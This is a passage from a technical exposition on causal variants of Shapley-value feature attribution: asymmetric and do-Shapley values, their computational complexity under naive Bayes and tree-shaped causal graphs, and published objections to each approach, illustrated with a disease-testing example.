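Companeetz and colleagues prove that limiting the orderings can remove the hardness that arises under naive Bayes distributions. They use the network itself as the causal graph, so the parent must come first in every ordering. For any class of models, asymmetric Shapley values then take polynomial time to compute under naive Bayes distributions if and only if ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time under product distributions.

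To prove the "if" direction, suppose we can compute SHAP scores for independent features. Every feature except the parent X0 joins a coalition that already contains X0. The other features are independent given X0, so we can replace the naive Bayes distribution with a product distribution that fixes X0 at its value in x and uses the other features' conditional probabilities given that value. The other features may follow X0 in any order, so their asymmetric values are their ordinary SHAP scores under the product distribution.

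The parent's own value is v({X0}) − v(∅). Here v({X0}) is the model's average output under the same product distribution, and v(∅) is a weighted average of two such averages, one for each value of X0. An algorithm for SHAP scores under product distributions also gives these averages, as the section on independent features showed.

For the converse, we can treat independent features as a naive Bayes distribution whose parent has no influence on the other features, so any feature can be the parent. If we compute the asymmetric values once with each feature as the parent and average the results, every ordering gets equal weight, and the averages are the ordinary SHAP scores.

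Asymmetric values are thus tractable under naive Bayes distributions for decision trees and linear regression, but still #P-hard for logistic regression.

In the disease example with likelihood ratios 2, 3 and 5, the model is F = X0, where X0 is the parent. The expected output is 0.5 before we know any features and 1 once we know X0, so the parent's asymmetric value is 0.5. The tests add nothing after that, so their asymmetric values are zero. The parent's SHAP score was about 0.220, and the tests shared the rest.

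The asymmetric value of 0.5 is easy to compute, but it does not help us compute the SHAP score of 0.220, because the two measure different things. The asymmetric value measures how much the disease status changes the expected output when nothing else is known. The SHAP score also counts how much the disease status adds once some test results are known, and those coalitions of tests make it hard to compute. The SHAP score may be more relevant for a doctor who sees the tests before making a diagnosis.

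Frye and colleagues also consider orderings that put effects before causes. They used a version of this to look for discrimination in synthetic college admissions data, placing the applicant's department before gender. Gender scored almost zero when it affected admission only through the choice of department, and clearly above zero when unreported referrals also favoured men.

Under naive Bayes, this reversal makes exact computation hard again. The parent comes last, and its value for F = X0 is easy to compute (1 − 30/31 ≈ 0.03 in the disease example). But the tests now join coalitions that contain only other tests. Suppose we add one more test, with ratio e^m, to the reduction from number partitioning. This test moves the posterior from about 0 to about 1 if the numbers already in the coalition add up to exactly half the total, and otherwise hardly changes it. We could therefore tell from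 its score whether a balanced split exists, so computing the score is NP-hard, at least if the ratios are given by their exponents.

### Equivalence classes of orderings

For other causal graphs, Companeetz and colleagues group the allowed orderings into equivalence classes. Two orderings are equivalent for a feature i if the same set of features comes before i in both, because i then contributes the same amount. For each class, we only need to calculate this contribution once and count the orderings.

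Suppose the graph is a rooted tree, in which every feature except the root has exactly one parent. The ancestors of i always come before it and its descendants always come after it, so the classes differ only in the unrelated features. Let f(y) be the number of ways to choose which features come before i from the branch that starts at an unrelated feature y. If y itself is left out, so is everything below it. If y is included, we can choose from each of its child branches separately. Therefore

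f(y) = 1 + Π over children z of y of f(z)

For a leaf y, the empty product is 1, so f(y) = 2. The number of classes is the product of f over the separate unrelated branches.

For example, let three chains of ten features hang from one root, and let i be the last feature of one chain. Anywhere from zero to ten features of each of the other two chains can come before i, so the roughly 5.6 trillion allowed orderings fall into 11 · 11 = 121 classes.

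Companeetz and colleagues prove that a tree with l leaves and depth h has at most h^l + 1 classes. They conclude that shallow trees have few classes, but the number of leaves matters more than the depth because it is the exponent. A naive Bayes star with 31 features is as shallow as a branching tree can be, yet each of its leaves has 2^29 classes, more than 500 million. The star's asymmetric values are tractable only because the features become independent once the parent is known.

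At the other extreme, a graph may fix the complete order. Each feature then has a single class, and all the scores can be computed from n + 1 values of v(S). The scores are therefore easy to compute under any distribution for which v(S) is easy to compute. This includes the distribution given by a dataset, even though conditional SHAP is #P-hard there. Frye and colleagues used such an order for brain recordings with 178 time steps. The scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the later steps added little to what the model could already predict.

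Companeetz and colleagues tested their method on the *Child* Bayesian network, after removing some links to make it a polytree. The polytree has 7.41 × 10^11 allowed orderings but only about 2,003 classes per feature on average, and finding all the classes took less than a second. The classes don't depend on the model, so they can be reused when the model changes. Their number is also quick to calculate in advance, which gives a rough forecast of the running time.

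If there are too many classes, we can sample allowed orderings instead. To draw one uniformly, the algorithm chooses the first feature with probability proportional to the number of allowed orderings that start with it, then chooses each remaining feature the same way. Counting orderings is intractable for general graphs, but Companeetz and colleagues give a method for polytrees that is fast when each feature has few neighbours. On *Child*, drawing 1,000 orderings took 1.1 seconds and 30,000 took 10.8. With 1,000 orderings, the average relative error was about 8 percent, and the largest relative errors occurred for scores close to zero.

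### Do-Shapley values

Do-Shapley values use causal knowledge in v(S) and keep all the orderings. They define

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

where Y is the outcome to explain, which can be a model's output. The "do" means that we set the features in S to their values in x by intervention. Their effects respond, but their causes do not. If we force a thermometer to show 40 degrees, for instance, the patient doesn't develop a fever. Interventional SHAP, despite its name, ignores the causal links between features, so there even the effects of a known feature do not respond.

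The disease example shows the difference if the model returns the third test, F = X3. This test is positive for 50 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, so the average output is 0.3. For a sick patient with three positive tests, the scores are:

| Feature | Conditional SHAP | Interventional SHAP | Asymmetric | Do-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X0 (disease) | 0.074 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
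| X1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 0.574 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Setting X0 to 1 raises the expected output from 0.3 to 0.5. The asymmetric value gives X0 all of this increase. The do-Shapley value gives it half, because X0 adds nothing in the orderings where X3 comes first. Setting X1 or X2 has no effect on the disease or on X3, so X1 and X2 get zero.

The causal graph also makes many coalitions redundant. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga et al., 2025) gives the example of a chain A → B → Y. Once we set B, also setting A has no effect on Y, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). A set is irreducible if each of its members has a path to Y that avoids all the other members. In the chain, the irreducible sets are ∅, {A} and {B}.

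*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses these sets to divide all coalitions into classes. Each class has a smallest member, which is irreducible, and a largest member, which adds every feature whose paths to Y are blocked by the smallest. All coalitions in between have the same value. A short formula gives the total Shapley weight of a class, so each score is a weighted sum with one term per class.

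To find the classes, the algorithm starts with the set of all features and identifies its irreducible core, the members that have an unblocked path to Y. Removing any one member of the core gives the largest set of another class, and repeating this step reaches every class. For A → B → Y, the algorithm goes from {A, B} to {A} and then to ∅. For r classes, d features and e arrows, the running time is proportional to r · (d + e + T), where T is the time to compute one v(S).

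The number of classes r is small if the features influence Y through a few long chains. A single chain of 30 features has 31 classes, counting the empty set. Three chains of ten features, each leading into Y, have 11³ = 1,331 classes, compared with about a billion coalitions. If Y depends on all 30 features directly, no feature blocks another and every coalition is its own class. This is a serious limitation for machine-learning models, because a model's output depends directly on all of its inputs. Parafita and colleagues reply that it is rarely advisable to use every available feature as an input.

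In random graphs with up to 20 features, Parafita and colleagues found that the share of coalitions left to evaluate approached the probability of an arrow between two features. If that probability is 0.1, about 90 percent of the coalitions can be skipped, but with 20 features about 100,000 of the 2^20 remain. They do not claim polynomial running time. Witter and colleagues learned causal graphs from 156 real datasets and found that r was often far below 2^d.

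It is also not always possible to estimate v(S) from data. If a hidden factor affects several variables, two causal models can fit the same data but imply different effects for the same intervention. Witter and colleagues prove that if the data and graph determine the effect of every single-feature intervention, they also determine v(S) for every coalition.

### Objections to the graph and to the asymmetry

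These methods require a causal graph, which is rarely available in full. Parafita and colleagues assume the graph is known and acknowledge that their results are sensitive to mistakes in it. Frye and colleagues argue that asymmetric values can work with partial knowledge. In census data with 12 features, they required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight. Sex had a fairly small ordinary SHAP value but the largest asymmetric value, because it helps predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

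Even this crude ordering reduces the number of coalitions to compute from 4,096 to 271. The software package in *shapr* (2025) likewise requires only a partial ordering. Frye and colleagues say that a domain expert should verify any causal information, since a wrong ordering would cancel the benefits.

Companeetz and colleagues note that using a Bayesian network as a causal graph is justified only if its arrows reflect real causes. The distribution in the disease example also fits a network in which X1 points to X0, and X0 points to X2 and X3. With F = X0, this graph puts X1 first and gives it a value of 1/6, which leaves 1/3 for X0 instead of 1/2. We can't determine from the data which of the two graphs is causal.

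Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Shapley Values* that defining v(S) by intervention uses causal knowledge better than restricting the orderings does. If a hidden cause makes two features dependent, neither has to come first, so asymmetric values equal conditional SHAP scores. These scores can be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores and that has no effect on the feature the model uses, whereas defining v(S) by intervention gives the ignored feature a score of zero.

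Heskes and colleagues also object to the loss of symmetry. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coin tosses, X1 and X2, is 1. For an input with output 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If we add an arrow from X1 to X2 that represents no influence, the asymmetric values become 0 for X1 and 1/2 for X2, although neither the model nor the distribution has changed.

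Frye and colleagues consider symmetry too restrictive, because it forces two features with identical information to share the credit even if one of them determines the other. Van de Wiel and colleagues make a similar argument about genes in cancer models. Removing the genes often barely lowers a model's accuracy, because the disease state carries much of the same information. Researchers might then conclude that the genes are irrelevant, even though they helped cause the disease state. Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time.

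Causal scores can also be misleading when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a test that measures blood glucose to diagnose diabetes. Changing the measured glucose would not change whether the patient has diabetes, so glucose has a do-Shapley value of zero for the diagnosis, even though it is informative. Asymmetric values give glucose credit here. But if the disease affects M and M affects X, M comes before X in the ordering and X gets zero, however well X predicts the disease on its own. If the arrows run the other way, from X through M to the outcome, X comes first and gets credit for the same association.
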